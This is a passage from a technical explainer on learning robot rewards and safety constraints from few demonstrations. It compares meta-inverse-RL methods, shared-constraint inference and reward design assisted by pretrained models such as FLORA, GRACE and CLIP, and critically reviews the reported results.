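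The program's second kind of evidence is artificial examples of forbidden behaviour, which it makes by altering the demonstrations. It tries 64 random variations of each 24-step stretch and keeps those with higher predicted scores than the original. A higher-scoring variation has to break the constraint somewhere, but not necessarily at every step, so the network's average output over the stretch only has to exceed a positive margin. Harmless steps can keep low values, which reduces the problem of conflicting labels.

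Zhang and colleagues checked these examples against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the selected variations contained a real violation. Looking ahead several steps was sometimes essential. In the HalfCheetah task, none of the selected variations broke the constraint on the first step, but 83 per cent were violating it by the last step.

Used alone, each kind of evidence fails in a different way. The next table shows what share of the behaviour in a separate set of recordings each version of the network allowed.

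| Task | Truly allowed | Altered trajectories only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant with a joint limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper with a joint limit | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah with a barrier | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker with a speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With only the altered trajectories, the network marked everything in these recordings as forbidden. With only the KKT conditions, it usually marked too little. Using both brought the share it marked closer to the true share on average, although it still marked too much in all five tasks. It also separated forbidden states from allowed ones poorly in some tasks. Given one of each, it would correctly pick the forbidden state 99 per cent of the time for HalfCheetah but only 60 per cent for the Hopper, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

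Robots trained with these constraints still broke the rules 35 to 97 per cent less often than robots trained with ICSDICE. Violating steps per 1,000 fell from 87.5 to 2.8 for the Ant with a speed limit, but only from 83.0 to 54.3 for HalfCheetah. Zhang and colleagues trained the robots' policies with the same procedure as ICSDICE, using 200,000 steps of imperfect behaviour, some of which broke the rules. The constraint network was not trained on this data, but the policies were, so the experiments don't show that a robot can learn the whole task from safe recordings alone.

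In four simulated mazes, the learned map overlapped with the true forbidden area by 71 per cent on average, against 43 per cent for ICSDICE. Overlap is the area that both maps mark as forbidden, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15 per cent of each map as forbidden. The result therefore shows that the network ranked places well, but gives little evidence of whether it would have put the boundary in the right place without that cutoff.

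The method also needs reliable reward gradients, because the KKT conditions compare them with the gradients of the constraint. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward formula with a network trained only to predict its values, violations in the HalfCheetah task rose from 54.3 to 133.5 steps per 1,000. Training the network to match the gradients as well reduced violations to 51.1, but this required the true gradients. Matching the gradients helped much less in the joint-limited Ant task, where violations remained at 67.0, compared with 15.3 using the original formula.

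For each robot task, the constraint network trained on 50 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps. The single-demonstration tests were easier because the program was given the form of the constraint and had to find only one number. Someone with one or two recordings of merging cars would therefore do better to propose a rule, such as one minimum gap for dry roads and another for rain, and use the recordings to estimate the two distances.

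## Adding demonstrations of related tasks

Someone with only two recordings of a driver merging may have many of the same driver changing lanes or joining roundabouts. These can help even though the safe distances are different. In the merging example, about ten of the 20 irrelevant facts the car logged explained the larger gap as well as rain did. Suppose the engineer adds five other manoeuvres, each recorded once on a dry road and once in rain, and the driver leaves extra room in rain every time. An irrelevant fact now remains a rival explanation only if it changes between the dry and wet recordings of all six manoeuvres. Each fact has a 1 in 64 chance of this, so the expected number of false explanations falls from ten to 0.3.

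The two merges are then needed only to determine the two distances. But this helps only if the same fact matters in every manoeuvre. If the driver ignores rain at roundabouts, the roundabout recordings will rule out the true explanation of the merges. Every method that uses related tasks makes some such assumption about what the tasks share.

### Learning where to start

In meta-learning, a program trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to learning rewards from images. Its method, MandRIL, learns starting parameters θ for a reward network, chosen so that a few steps of maximum entropy IRL lead to a good reward for a new task.

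1. Take a training task and split its demonstrations into two groups.
2. Starting from θ, use one group to take a few steps of maximum entropy IRL. This gives an adapted reward with parameters φ.
3. Check how probable the other group is under the adapted reward.
4. Change θ to make that group more probable, and repeat with other tasks.

With a single step of size α, step 2 is

φ = θ − α × (slope of the IRL loss on the first group)

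Ordinary pretraining would look for the one reward that best suits all the training tasks. If half the tasks involve fetching a cup and half involve fetching a book, that reward is a compromise between them. MandRIL instead looks for parameters that can be quickly adapted into a reward for fetching cups using one demonstration with a cup. This takes more computation, because step 4 must calculate how a change in θ alters the result of step 2. The program needs a model of every training environment and has to solve the planning problem in each one repeatedly.

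The delivery task shows how much the starting weight can matter. In the version with two routes, the laboratory route earns 10 plus the laboratory weight w, and the corridor route earns 9. The porter takes the corridor once, β is 1, and the learner takes five steps of size 1. Starting from w = 0, it reaches −2.3. If it has learned from similar buildings to start from −6, it ends at −6.03, because it already predicts the corridor trip. When repairs reduce the corridor's value to 7, a robot with the first weight cuts through the laboratory (7.7 against 7) and a robot with the second takes the corridor (4.0 against 7). The robot's choice now depends on experience from other buildings instead of an arbitrary regulariser setting.

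Xu and colleagues describe the learned starting point θ as a prior, a judgement made before seeing the new demonstrations about which rewards are plausible. For a linear model with a quadratic loss, taking a few steps from θ gives exactly the most probable answer under a bell-shaped prior centred on θ. For a neural network, they call this equivalence a coarse approximation.

They tested MandRIL on aerial images of a game world, where an agent had to reach one object, avoid two others and prefer dirt to grass. They trained it on 1,000 tasks and tested it on 32. Each method learned a reward from demonstrations in one arrangement of the objects, and that reward then had to work in other arrangements. MandRIL managed this with fewer than ten demonstrations, even with objects it had never seen. IRL from scratch needed about 20 to match it, and ordinary pretraining on all the tasks did worse than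 no pretraining.

The other test used simulated houses, with 1,004 training tasks. In each task, the agent had to go to an object or place, or carry an object from one place to another. There were 236 test tasks in familiar houses and 173 in new ones, each with five demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Going to a place, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Going to a place, new houses |
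|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| IRL after ordinary pretraining | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL before adapting | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL after adapting | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

The gain over learning from scratch is 8 to 10 percentage points for carrying and 1 to 3 for going to a place. Xu and colleagues also report overall success rates for MandRIL of 77.3 per cent in familiar houses and 82.6 per cent in new ones, but these don't match the separate rates for the two kinds of task. The overall rates in the table's other rows imply that about half the tasks in familiar houses, and two thirds in new houses, involved only going to a place. With that mix, MandRIL's overall rates should be about 72 and 80 per cent.

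Learning from scratch was also hard to beat because the program had a complete model of each test house and an average of about 2,258 views of it. Those views were already labeled with 61 classes of object, so no method had to learn what a cup looks like. Most people with five recordings wouldn't have this much information.

### Inferring which task the demonstrator is doing

If every past delivery went to one of ten offices, a new demonstration has to show only which of them the delivery is for. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) built a learner on this principle in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*. An inference network turns one demonstration into a hidden task variable m, which consists of a few numbers. A reward network takes the state and m as input, so the same network can produce a different reward for each task. Nobody has to sort the training demonstrations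 by task.

The reward network could ignore m and learn an average reward for all the tasks. To prevent this, the method, PEMIRL, adds a mutual information term, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about m. The program infers m from a demonstration, runs its policy with that value, and rewards the networks if the inference network can recover m from the resulting trajectory. It trains the rest as AIRL does, including the shaping terms that separate the reward from how the environment works.

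Yu and colleagues used 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks in each of three simulated domains: a point moving through a maze, a robot arm sweeping an object, and another arm pushing a mug. The tasks in each domain differed in the goal's position. A fourth domain, an Ant walking forwards or backwards, had only those two tasks, so its results are weak evidence about learning new tasks.

With one demonstration in an unchanged environment, PEMIRL's policy came close to the expert in most domains. In the maze it scored −7.4, against −5.2 for the expert and −18.2 for AIRL without a hidden variable. But a method that used the same hidden variable to copy actions, without learning a reward, did slightly better, at −6.7. The advantage of learning a reward appeared when the researchers moved the maze's barrier to the other side or disabled two of the Ant's legs.

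| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Best copied policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

Copied policies kept steering towards the old gap in the barrier. PEMIRL's reward still favoured reaching the goal, so a new policy could learn another route by trial and error. This took 5.4 million simulated steps in the maze, compared with 4 million using the true reward. Training on the related tasks had already taken 32 million steps, which required a simulator as well as recordings.

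### Related recordings without their environments

A company may have thousands of recordings of robots cleaning different rooms but no way to rebuild those rooms for practice. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) addresses this case with a method called MPG. MPG learns from a few demonstrations of the new task and many demonstrations of other tasks, and it uses trial and error only in the new task's environment. It builds its reward from two networks.

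One is a discriminator d, which takes a whole demonstration, a state and an action, and estimates the probability that an expert doing the demonstrated task would take that action in that state. Its positive examples pair a demonstration with a step from the same task, and its negative examples use a step from another task or from the learner's own behaviour. Training on many tasks lets it learn general patterns, such as that the gripper should approach whichever object the demonstrator moved. It can then recognise good behaviour when that object is somewhere new.

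This training gives low scores to steps that all tasks share. If leaving the dock is equally common in the new task, the other tasks and the learner's behaviour, ordinary classification with equal weights would give it a score of one third. The discriminator also gives little guidance to a robot that has strayed far from expert behaviour, since every nearby step may score close to zero.

The other network, the proximity function p, covers those situations. Despite its name, it is larger the further a state is from the demonstrated behaviour. Training makes p as large as possible on the learner's states, subject to two conditions:

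p(demonstrated state) = 0

p(state) ≤ p(next state) + ζ

ζ is the cost of one step. The second condition is a triangle inequality. If the robot can move from one state to another in one step, the first state can be at most one step further away than the second. For example, if the robot is in a store room and its recorded moves include a two-step route and a four-step route back to the corridor, the short route limits p to 2ζ and the long one limits it to 4ζ. Both limits apply, so p can be at most 2ζ, the length of the shortest route back that the robot has tried. Liu and Zhang compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get.

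The network only approximates this solution, because training penalises violations of the conditions instead of ruling them out. The program also adds the learner's own states to the demonstrated ones if the discriminator's confidence in them passes a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. This helps when there are only two demonstrations to measure distance from, but the discriminator's mistakes can then cause errors in the proximity function too.

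The combined reward for a move is

d(state, action) + λ × (p(state) − p(next state))

With the published settings of ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, the reward is 0.1 for a step back towards the demonstrated behaviour and −0.1 for a step away. The discriminator adds at most 1. If p stays fixed and there is no discounting, the proximity terms over a whole run sum to λ × (p at the start − p at the end), so the robot gains nothing by wandering off and coming back. It also gains nothing from these terms by continuing along the demonstrated path, where p is zero everywhere, so the incentive to finish the task has to come from the discriminator.

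The program first trains the policy to copy the demonstrated actions. It then updates the discriminator, the proximity function and the policy in turn as the robot collects new experience, and part of the policy's training continues to reward copying.

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, block stacking and seven tasks with a simulated robot arm. The starting positions varied, and the table and distracting objects also varied in the arm tasks. For each task, the results table compares the success rates, in per cent, of MPG and the best of nine other methods.

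| Task | Demonstrations of the task | MPG | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| Block stacking | 25 | 61.6 | 25.9 |
| Open drawer | 5 | 94.1 | 66.4 |
| Lock door | 10 | 57.6 | 52.0 |
| Unlock door | 5 | 78.6 | 61.4 |
| Slide plate back | 5 | 63.9 | 35.5 |
| Open door | 2 | 97.0 | 50.2 |
| Pull lever | 25 | 93.2 | 52.2 |
| Press button behind wall | 10 | 90.5 | 69.0 |

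MPG averaged 81.2 per cent across the tasks. Choosing the best other method for each task gives an average 24.7 points lower. The best single alternative, a policy that copies actions and takes a demonstration as input, averaged 40.7 per cent. Some comparisons on individual tasks are uncertain because each uses five training runs. MPG led by 5.6 points on locking the door, but the 95 per cent interval is 31.8 points either side of its average, so that lead could easily be chance.

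PEMIRL averaged only 11.0 per cent, although it had access to the other tasks' environments. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the fixed training budget, which PEMIRL had to spread over all the tasks. The result is therefore better evidence of how inefficient meta-learning is when only one task matters than of how well PEMIRL works with unlimited training.

The small numbers of demonstrations also exclude most of the data used. For the maze and block stacking, MPG used 200 demonstrations of each of three other tasks. For the arm, it used 200 of each of ten other tasks. Learning to open a door from two demonstrations therefore took 2,000 demonstrations of other tasks. Liu and Zhang drew those tasks from a pool that included closing a door. All the tasks used measured positions instead of camera images.

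Liu and Zhang tested what the related tasks contributed by removing parts of the method on five of the tasks. The combined reward did better than either part alone. Without the other tasks' demonstrations, MPG usually did about as well as with the proximity function alone, so most of the discriminator's value came from those demonstrations. Block stacking improved when the number of other tasks rose from two to four but not from four to eight, while lever pulling barely improved with more tasks. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, MPG averaged 85 per cent, against 70 per cent for three standard methods, a smaller lead than with few demonstrations.

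MPG's reward is less reusable than PEMIRL's. MPG learns its reward alongside one policy, and Liu and Zhang state that this reward cannot train a new policy from scratch. An engineer can use MPG to train a robot to open one kind of door, but needs a different method to find out what the demonstrator valued or to prepare for changes to the building.

### Separating "forbidden" from "not needed"

When learning constraints, demonstrations of related tasks can correct the mistake that has come up most often so far, which is banning a place because the demonstrator had no reason to go there. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) observe that many safety rules don't depend on the task. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If each task takes the demonstrator to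 different places, the combined demonstrations show more of what the rule allows.

In the building with three routes to the office, we could not tell from one trip down the corridor whether the yard was forbidden or merely slow. Now suppose the porter also takes a parcel from the dock to the gatehouse, and goes through the yard. That route takes two moves, while the laboratory route takes three and the corridor route four. With β = 1, the probabilities of the two trips under each set of bans are as follows.

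| Bans | Office trip by the corridor | Gatehouse trip by the yard | Both trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.163 |
| Yard | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.644 |
| Laboratory and yard | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the office trip alone, banning both the yard and the laboratory gives the best fit. The gatehouse trip rules that out, and banning only the laboratory becomes the best explanation. The gatehouse trip also adds a little evidence that the laboratory is banned, because the porter again didn't use it when it was the second-best route. A second trip to the office would instead have made the false ban on the yard look more likely.

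Kim and colleagues turned this into a procedure for tasks too large to list every route. It requires the reward for each task.

1. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. Pool the behaviour of all these policies, and pool the demonstrations of all the tasks.
3. Choose a new constraint that assigns high cost to what the policies do and the demonstrators don't. Every demonstrator must stay within the limit.
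4. Return to step 1.

With no constraint, the robot would go through the laboratory to the office and through the yard to the gatehouse. In the pooled data, the robot and the porter each go through the yard once, so those visits cancel out. Only the robot goes through the laboratory, so the laboratory's cost rises.

Learning a constraint from each task separately and combining them afterwards doesn't work as well. The constraint learned from the office trip alone would ban the laboratory and the yard, while the one learned from the gatehouse trip alone would ban the laboratory and the corridor. Keeping every ban would close all three routes. Averaging the constraints has a similar problem with more tasks, because a place needed for two tasks out of ten may still be banned by the constraints from the other eight.

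Kim and colleagues tested learning from related tasks in a simulated maze with ten goals, where the robot could pass through walls but was penalized for it. The constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints, or taking the strictest value at each point, also gave a poor map of the walls. Training one network on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls. In the same study, a single task was enough to recover a constraint almost exactly when its form was given in advance, as a speed limit or a straight boundary.

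Ten tasks are far fewer than the theory requires. To identify an arbitrary constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must prevent each expert from earning a higher reward. A grid of 100 cells with four moves would require 400 policies. They also prove a weaker result, which covers only how well the robot behaves on average over new tasks of the same kind. With the constants in their proof, choosing among 1,000 candidate constraints takes about 530 tasks to keep the error within a tenth of the largest possible difference in cost, with 95 per cent confidence. As with the earlier bounds, simple cases can need far fewer tasks.

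The weaker guarantee does not require optimal demonstrators. The learned policy is meant to earn at least as much reward as the demonstrator while being about as safe, so a clumsy but careful porter is an acceptable demonstrator.

Researchers have since used this approach for other kinds of constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses it to learn functions that a controller can use to keep a robot inside a safe region. *ILCL* (2025) compares it with a method for learning rules about the order and timing of events, in simulated navigation, wiping and peg-insertion tasks. A cost assigned to each place cannot express a rule such as "scan the parcel before delivering it" unless the state records whether the parcel has been scanned.

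### When the rewards are unknown as well

Kim and colleagues' method requires knowing what each demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that every demonstrator respected the same constraints. Its method, CoCoRL, builds a safe set from the demonstrated behaviour and all its convex combinations, which are weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

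Suppose the total cost of a trip is a weighted sum of its feature totals, with unknown weights c and an unknown limit ε. If two demonstrators have totals μ₁ and μ₂ and both stay within the limit, then for any share a between 0 and 1,

c · (a × μ₁ + (1 − a) × μ₂) = a × (c · μ₁) + (1 − a) × (c · μ₂) ≤ ε

The mixture is safe whatever the weights and the limit are. For example, suppose one porter spends 12 seconds of a trip at full speed and 2 seconds near people, and another spends 2 seconds at full speed and 10 near people. A robot that spends 7 seconds at full speed and 6 near people lies halfway between them, so it obeys every rule of this form that both porters obey. A robot that spends 12 seconds at full speed and 10 near people lies outside the set. Both porters obey a rule that limits the two times to 14 seconds combined, but this robot would break it.

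The features still have to capture what makes behaviour dangerous. The robot with 7 and 6 seconds could do both at once, driving at full speed past people, which perhaps neither porter did. The guarantee covers this only if time spent at full speed near people is a separate feature.

With one demonstration, the safe set contains only that demonstration's totals, and adding a second extends it to the line between the two. The method is therefore conservative when data are scarce, and it does not require knowing the reward. Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to mixtures of old behaviour may perform very badly on a new task. This criticism is strongest when the features describe individual places, since no mixture of trips to the office and the gatehouse reaches the canteen. Features such as speed and time near people can apply to any destination, and in their tests Lindner and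 colleagues transferred constraints to different tasks.

Kim and colleagues fit a separate multiplier λ for each task because the penalty that enforces a fixed limit differs from task to task, just as it changed during the repairs in the delivery task. They cite an impossibility result by Lindner and colleagues that explains why it isn't enough to run ordinary IRL on all the demonstrations together and treat whatever the tasks have in common as a penalty.

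Unknown rewards can also be handled by planning the demonstrations so that some reveal only the reward. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system for controlling robots with language, assumes that tasks share the parameters of both their costs and their constraints. In half of the demonstrations for each example task, avoiding the unsafe region changes the best path, and in the other half it makes no difference. In the delivery building, a demonstration of the second kind could be a trip for which the laboratory was never a short cut. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows demonstrators to have different objectives. It infers their common constraints and individual preferences together, even when the preferences conflict.

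### When the new task is unlike the old ones

The choice between these methods depends first on what someone has kept from the old tasks.

| Method | Needed from the old tasks | Needed for the new task |
|---|---|---|
| MandRIL (Xu and colleagues) | Demonstrations sorted by task, and a model of each environment | A few demonstrations and a model of the environment |
| PEMIRL (Yu and colleagues) | Unsorted demonstrations and a simulator | One demonstration, plus a simulator if the environment has changed |
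| MPG (Liu and Zhang) | Demonstrations sorted by task | A few demonstrations and practice in the environment |
| Shared constraint (Kim and colleagues) | Demonstrations, rewards and a simulator | The reward and a simulator |
| CoCoRL (Lindner and colleagues) | Safe demonstrations, with shared features | The reward and access to the environment |

A person whose only data is one recording of a new task cannot use any of these methods. Someone who also has recordings of other tasks must still judge whether those tasks are related enough. The three reward-learning studies provide little evidence about how closely related the tasks must be, because their tests involved new goals, objects or rooms within a familiar family of tasks.

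MandRIL's main risk is in situations that the new demonstrations don't cover. Suppose this laboratory is harmless and the porter avoids it only because avoiding its heavy doors is worth a detour of up to 2 points. The weight that started at −6 will stay near −6 after a corridor trip, and the robot will make needless detours during repairs. A recorded trip through the laboratory during the repairs would correct the weight quickly, since five steps of size 1 would move it to −2.4. So a misleading start does the most harm when the only demonstration agrees with the learner's initial prediction.

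PEMIRL can describe a new task only through its hidden variable m. If every training task was a delivery to some office, a demonstration of collecting parcels will still produce a value of m, and the reward may send the robot to whichever office seems to best match what the porter did. The method doesn't warn the user that the task is unlike the training tasks. MPG is partly protected because its proximity function starts from the new task's own demonstrations, but a discriminator trained on unsuitable tasks can reward the wrong steps and add wrong states to the demonstrated ones.

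Before using the new task, anyone with several old tasks can set one of them aside, keep only one or two of its demonstrations, and see whether the remaining tasks help the program learn it. The comparison should include learning from scratch, which beat ordinary pretraining in both of Xu and colleagues' tests.

Kim and colleagues' procedure can allow unsafe behaviour, while CoCoRL can forbid safe behaviour. Suppose the canteen is next to a boiler room that no porter has entered and that no earlier task gave the robot a reason to enter. Kim and colleagues' procedure has no evidence for banning the boiler room, so a robot sent to the canteen may cut through it even if it is dangerous. CoCoRL, with a feature for each room, would keep the robot out of the boiler room, but also out of the canteen until someone records a safe trip there.

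## Using pretrained vision and language models

A pretrained model is a network already trained on a very large collection of images, text or video. A person with one or two recordings can use it as another source of outside knowledge when there are no demonstrations of related tasks.

In the merging example, about ten of the 20 irrelevant facts that the car logged explained the driver's larger gap as well as rain did. A language model given the names of these facts would probably favour rain over the radio. If it rates rain as 100 times as plausible as each rival, rain has 100/110, or 91 per cent, of the probability. But most of this confidence comes from the model, since rain already had 100/120, or 83 per cent, before anyone recorded a merge. If the driver was responding to something the model rates as implausible, two recordings would not correct the mistake.

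Pretrained models can replace hand-crafted features in three ways. A vision model can turn images into a simpler representation, such as the positions of objects. A language model can write the reward or rule as a program. A vision-language model, which compares pictures with text, can score how well behaviour matches a description or a video.

### Tracking objects instead of pixels

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, learned rewards for a real robot arm from five demonstrations per task. (They are not the team behind MandRIL.) Opening a box, for example, looks different whenever the box, its position or the camera changes, but a reward network trained on a few videos tends to memorise the pixels. Their method, FLORA, keeps only how the relevant objects move relative to one another.

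For each type of task, either a person marks the gripper, the object and the target in one reference image, which takes about a minute, or a detection program finds them. At the start of each new run, the pretrained vision model DINOv2 finds the same parts in the new image. A tracking program then follows points on them in three dimensions, and FLORA expresses the points in coordinates centred on the object, so they depend little on colour, texture or camera angle.

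Anything that nobody marked drops out too, and so would the rain in the merging example, which has no points to track.

A short program uses the tracked points to compute a potential φ, which measures how far the task has progressed. A language model writes candidate programs, and a numerical search adjusts their thresholds and weights. A candidate scores well if its potential rises over time in the demonstrations, if it rarely produces a negative shaping reward, and if it divides the task into the same stages that another language-model step labeled. The method uses three demonstrations to tune the numbers and two to check the result. The language model then receives the best candidates with their scores and revises them.

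The robot's reward for each move is

success signal + γ × φ(next state) − φ(current state) + milestone term

The terms with φ are potential-based shaping, so they can speed up training but don't define the goal. Someone still has to supply a signal that indicates success.

If the robot lifts a bulb and drops it at the last moment, φ falls back and the run earns about as much as one in which the robot never touched the bulb. Xu and colleagues therefore add the milestone term, a second potential that depends on the highest level of progress so far and never falls. They prove that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged in tasks that continue indefinitely with discounting. But if a run stops, the second potential is not zero at the end, so it doesn't fully cancel and the run keeps some credit for partial progress.

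The table shows successes out of 20 attempts on the real arm. ReWiND is a competing reward model trained on the same demonstrations plus a large collection of other robot videos.

| Task | Minutes of training | FLORA | ReWiND | Success signal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open box | 20 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Insert peg | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Unscrew bulb | 60 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Open box in a new position | 30 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
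| Open box, camera turned by about 45° | 30 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Open first new box | 30 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Open second new box | 30 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

ReWiND caught up with FLORA on the first two tasks after 40 minutes, so FLORA's advantage there was speed. In the last four rows, the researchers reused the reward from the original box but trained a new policy each time. The policies also needed demonstrations to start from, five for most tasks and 20 for the bulb.

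Simulation tests give some idea of what would happen with fewer than five demonstrations. Xu and colleagues measured how closely the learned reward and the simulator's own reward agreed in ranking successful, partly successful and random runs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. With five demonstrations, agreement was 0.80 with objects in familiar positions and 0.57 after they were moved 40 centimetres. With three, it was still 0.80 in familiar positions but fell to 0.42 in the new ones. The spread of the demonstrations could matter more than their number. On a lever-pulling task, five demonstrations from across the full range of positions gave 0.92 in new positions, while five from one eighth of the range gave 0.17. Xu and colleagues did not test one or two demonstrations, which could cover very little of that range.

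The program itself also contributed. When the researchers replaced it with a neural network that received the same tracked points, the potential's correlation with time rose slightly, from 0.97 to 0.99, but agreement on the order of runs fell from 0.80 to 0.60. With only five successful runs and no failures to learn from, a network can learn to output a rising number without learning what progress is.

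A potential that has to rise with time is also a problem when the robot needs to move backwards. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it out and try another angle, but the shaping reward penalises pulling it out. In theory, shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, but a robot with an hour of practice may never find that behaviour.

### Searching for reward code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the whole reward, including the goal. It needs demonstrations and negative examples, which come from an agent acting at random or from recordings of other tasks. An evolutionary search then repeatedly alters the best candidate rewards and keeps the improvements.

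1. Show the language model some of the demonstrations and ask for several reward functions in Python.
2. Run each function on the demonstrated states and the negative states, and compute its fitness.
3. Choose functions to revise, favouring those with higher fitness. For each one, give the language model the code, some states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and ask for a corrected version.
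4. Keep the fittest functions and return to step 2.
5. Optionally, train an agent on the best reward, add the agent's runs to the negative examples, and repeat the search.

Fitness uses the discriminator from AIRL. For a state s with reward r(s), and with π as the policy's probability of the action,

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π)

fitness = average of log D over demonstrated states + average of log(1 − D) over negative states

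A function therefore scores well if it gives high rewards to demonstrated states and low rewards to the others. AIRL improves a network by following the gradient of this score. Code has no such gradient, so GRACE uses the language model to generate candidate changes.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, doors and objects. GRACE received eight demonstrations and eight random runs per task, while GAIL received 2,000 demonstrations. The next table gives the success rates (%) on some of the tasks for agents trained on each reward.

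| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100 | 35 | 100 |
| Open two doors | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Open a door at a given location | 39 | 40 | 100 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79 | 20 | 35 |
| Move two balls to the right rooms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One reward for many tasks | 95 | 31 | 92 |

GRACE can beat the true reward because the true reward arrives only on success, while the generated code can also give partial credit for getting closer. The researchers themselves designed the two tasks with the key and the two balls, so that the language model could not have seen them in its training data. GRACE did much worse than the true reward on the first task, and no method solved the second.

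The comparison with GAIL also gives GRACE an advantage. BabyAI in effect supplied the features to GRACE's code, as an array giving the type and colour of the object in every cell, while GAIL's reward network had to work from images. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that code is poorly suited to raw images, and that even "navigate to the cat" is hard to program because someone has to define a cat. On the simulated humanoid, which has many measurements, GRACE scored 5,921 at best, against 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. GRACE needed about 2,000 language model calls on average for each simulated body.

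With one demonstration per BabyAI task, the rewards were better than guesswork, but it took eight to make them perfectly accurate on separate test runs. With enough demonstrations, one random run was nearly enough as a negative example. Random runs are easy to collect in a simulated grid, but collecting them by steering a real car at random would be dangerous.

### What readable code lets a person check

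GRACE also learned a reward for setting a timer on an Android phone, using 12 recordings of people doing it and negative examples from other apps. The published program gives the full 100 points as soon as the digits on the screen match the request, whether or not the timer is running. If an instruction contains no number, the program defaults to 60 seconds. Someone who reads the code can find both rules in a few minutes and change them, whereas with a neural network they would have to guess that such cases existed and test for them.

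Comments in the code are less reliable. In the reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a comment describes a "bonus" for negative values of the first measurement. But the line adds twice the smaller of 0 and that measurement, so a value of −1 is penalised by 2. A later line subtracts 2 for a value of +1, so the two lines together penalise positive and negative values equally, although the comments describe a preference for negative ones. A person who read only the comments would misunderstand the reward, but running the function on −1 and +1 would reveal the error. Even after this check, a reader would know only what the expert's measurements usually looked like, not why those values are good.

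A condition missing from the reward code is harder to spot than a wrong one. On the task with two doors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. In BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example, and both doors are open in that state regardless of which was opened first. They note that a relevant negative example fixes such errors, but finding one requires somebody to know that the order matters, and nothing in the code indicates that it does.

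Rules about how to reach a goal have the same problem. If the porter's last state is "parcel in the office", a reward for delivery fits perfectly but includes no penalty for entering the laboratory. If the language model sees every state of the trip, it might penalise both the laboratory and the yard, since the porter entered neither. Readable code helps here, because an engineer who knows that the yard is merely slow can delete the penalty for it.

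### Scoring behaviour against a description

Instead of writing a program, a person can use a vision-language model to score how well a picture or video matches what they want. In 2023, RoboCLIP computed a reward from a single demonstration by measuring how similar a video of the agent's behavior was to the demonstration video. Other methods replaced the demonstration with a sentence and used CLIP, which was trained to give matching images and captions similar internal representations.

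Scores from pretrained vision-language models often track progress on a task poorly without further training. When Xu and colleagues tried LIV, a vision-language reward model, its score had a correlation of −0.13 with time in successful runs. Training on the five demonstrations raised this correlation to 0.78, but the agreement between LIV's ranking of runs and the simulator's was only 0.42.

For safety, the attraction is early warning. A simulator usually records a cost only once a car has hit something, whereas a picture may show the barrier coming. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, claimed in June that a frozen CLIP model, meaning one that receives no further training, could provide this warning. They compared each camera image with four captions describing safe driving and four describing danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The safe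 score became a bonus in the reward. The danger score entered the update of λ, the penalty per unit of cost:

λ ← λ + η₁ × (average cost − limit) + η₂ × (average danger score − τ)

Here η₁ and η₂ weight each term, and τ is a reference level for danger. A confidence value κ scales the reward bonus and grows with the difference between the safe and danger scores.

In September the same researchers published a larger evaluation, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. Both papers report how often an episode in the MetaDrive driving simulator was a catastrophe, meaning its cost exceeded four times the limit. The table shows the percentage of catastrophic episodes for agents trained without and with CLIP.

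| Traffic and map | June, without | June, with | September, without | September, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 35 | 14.0 | 32.7 |
| Medium | 41 | 26 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| Hard | 33 | 31 | 31.6 | 19.4 |
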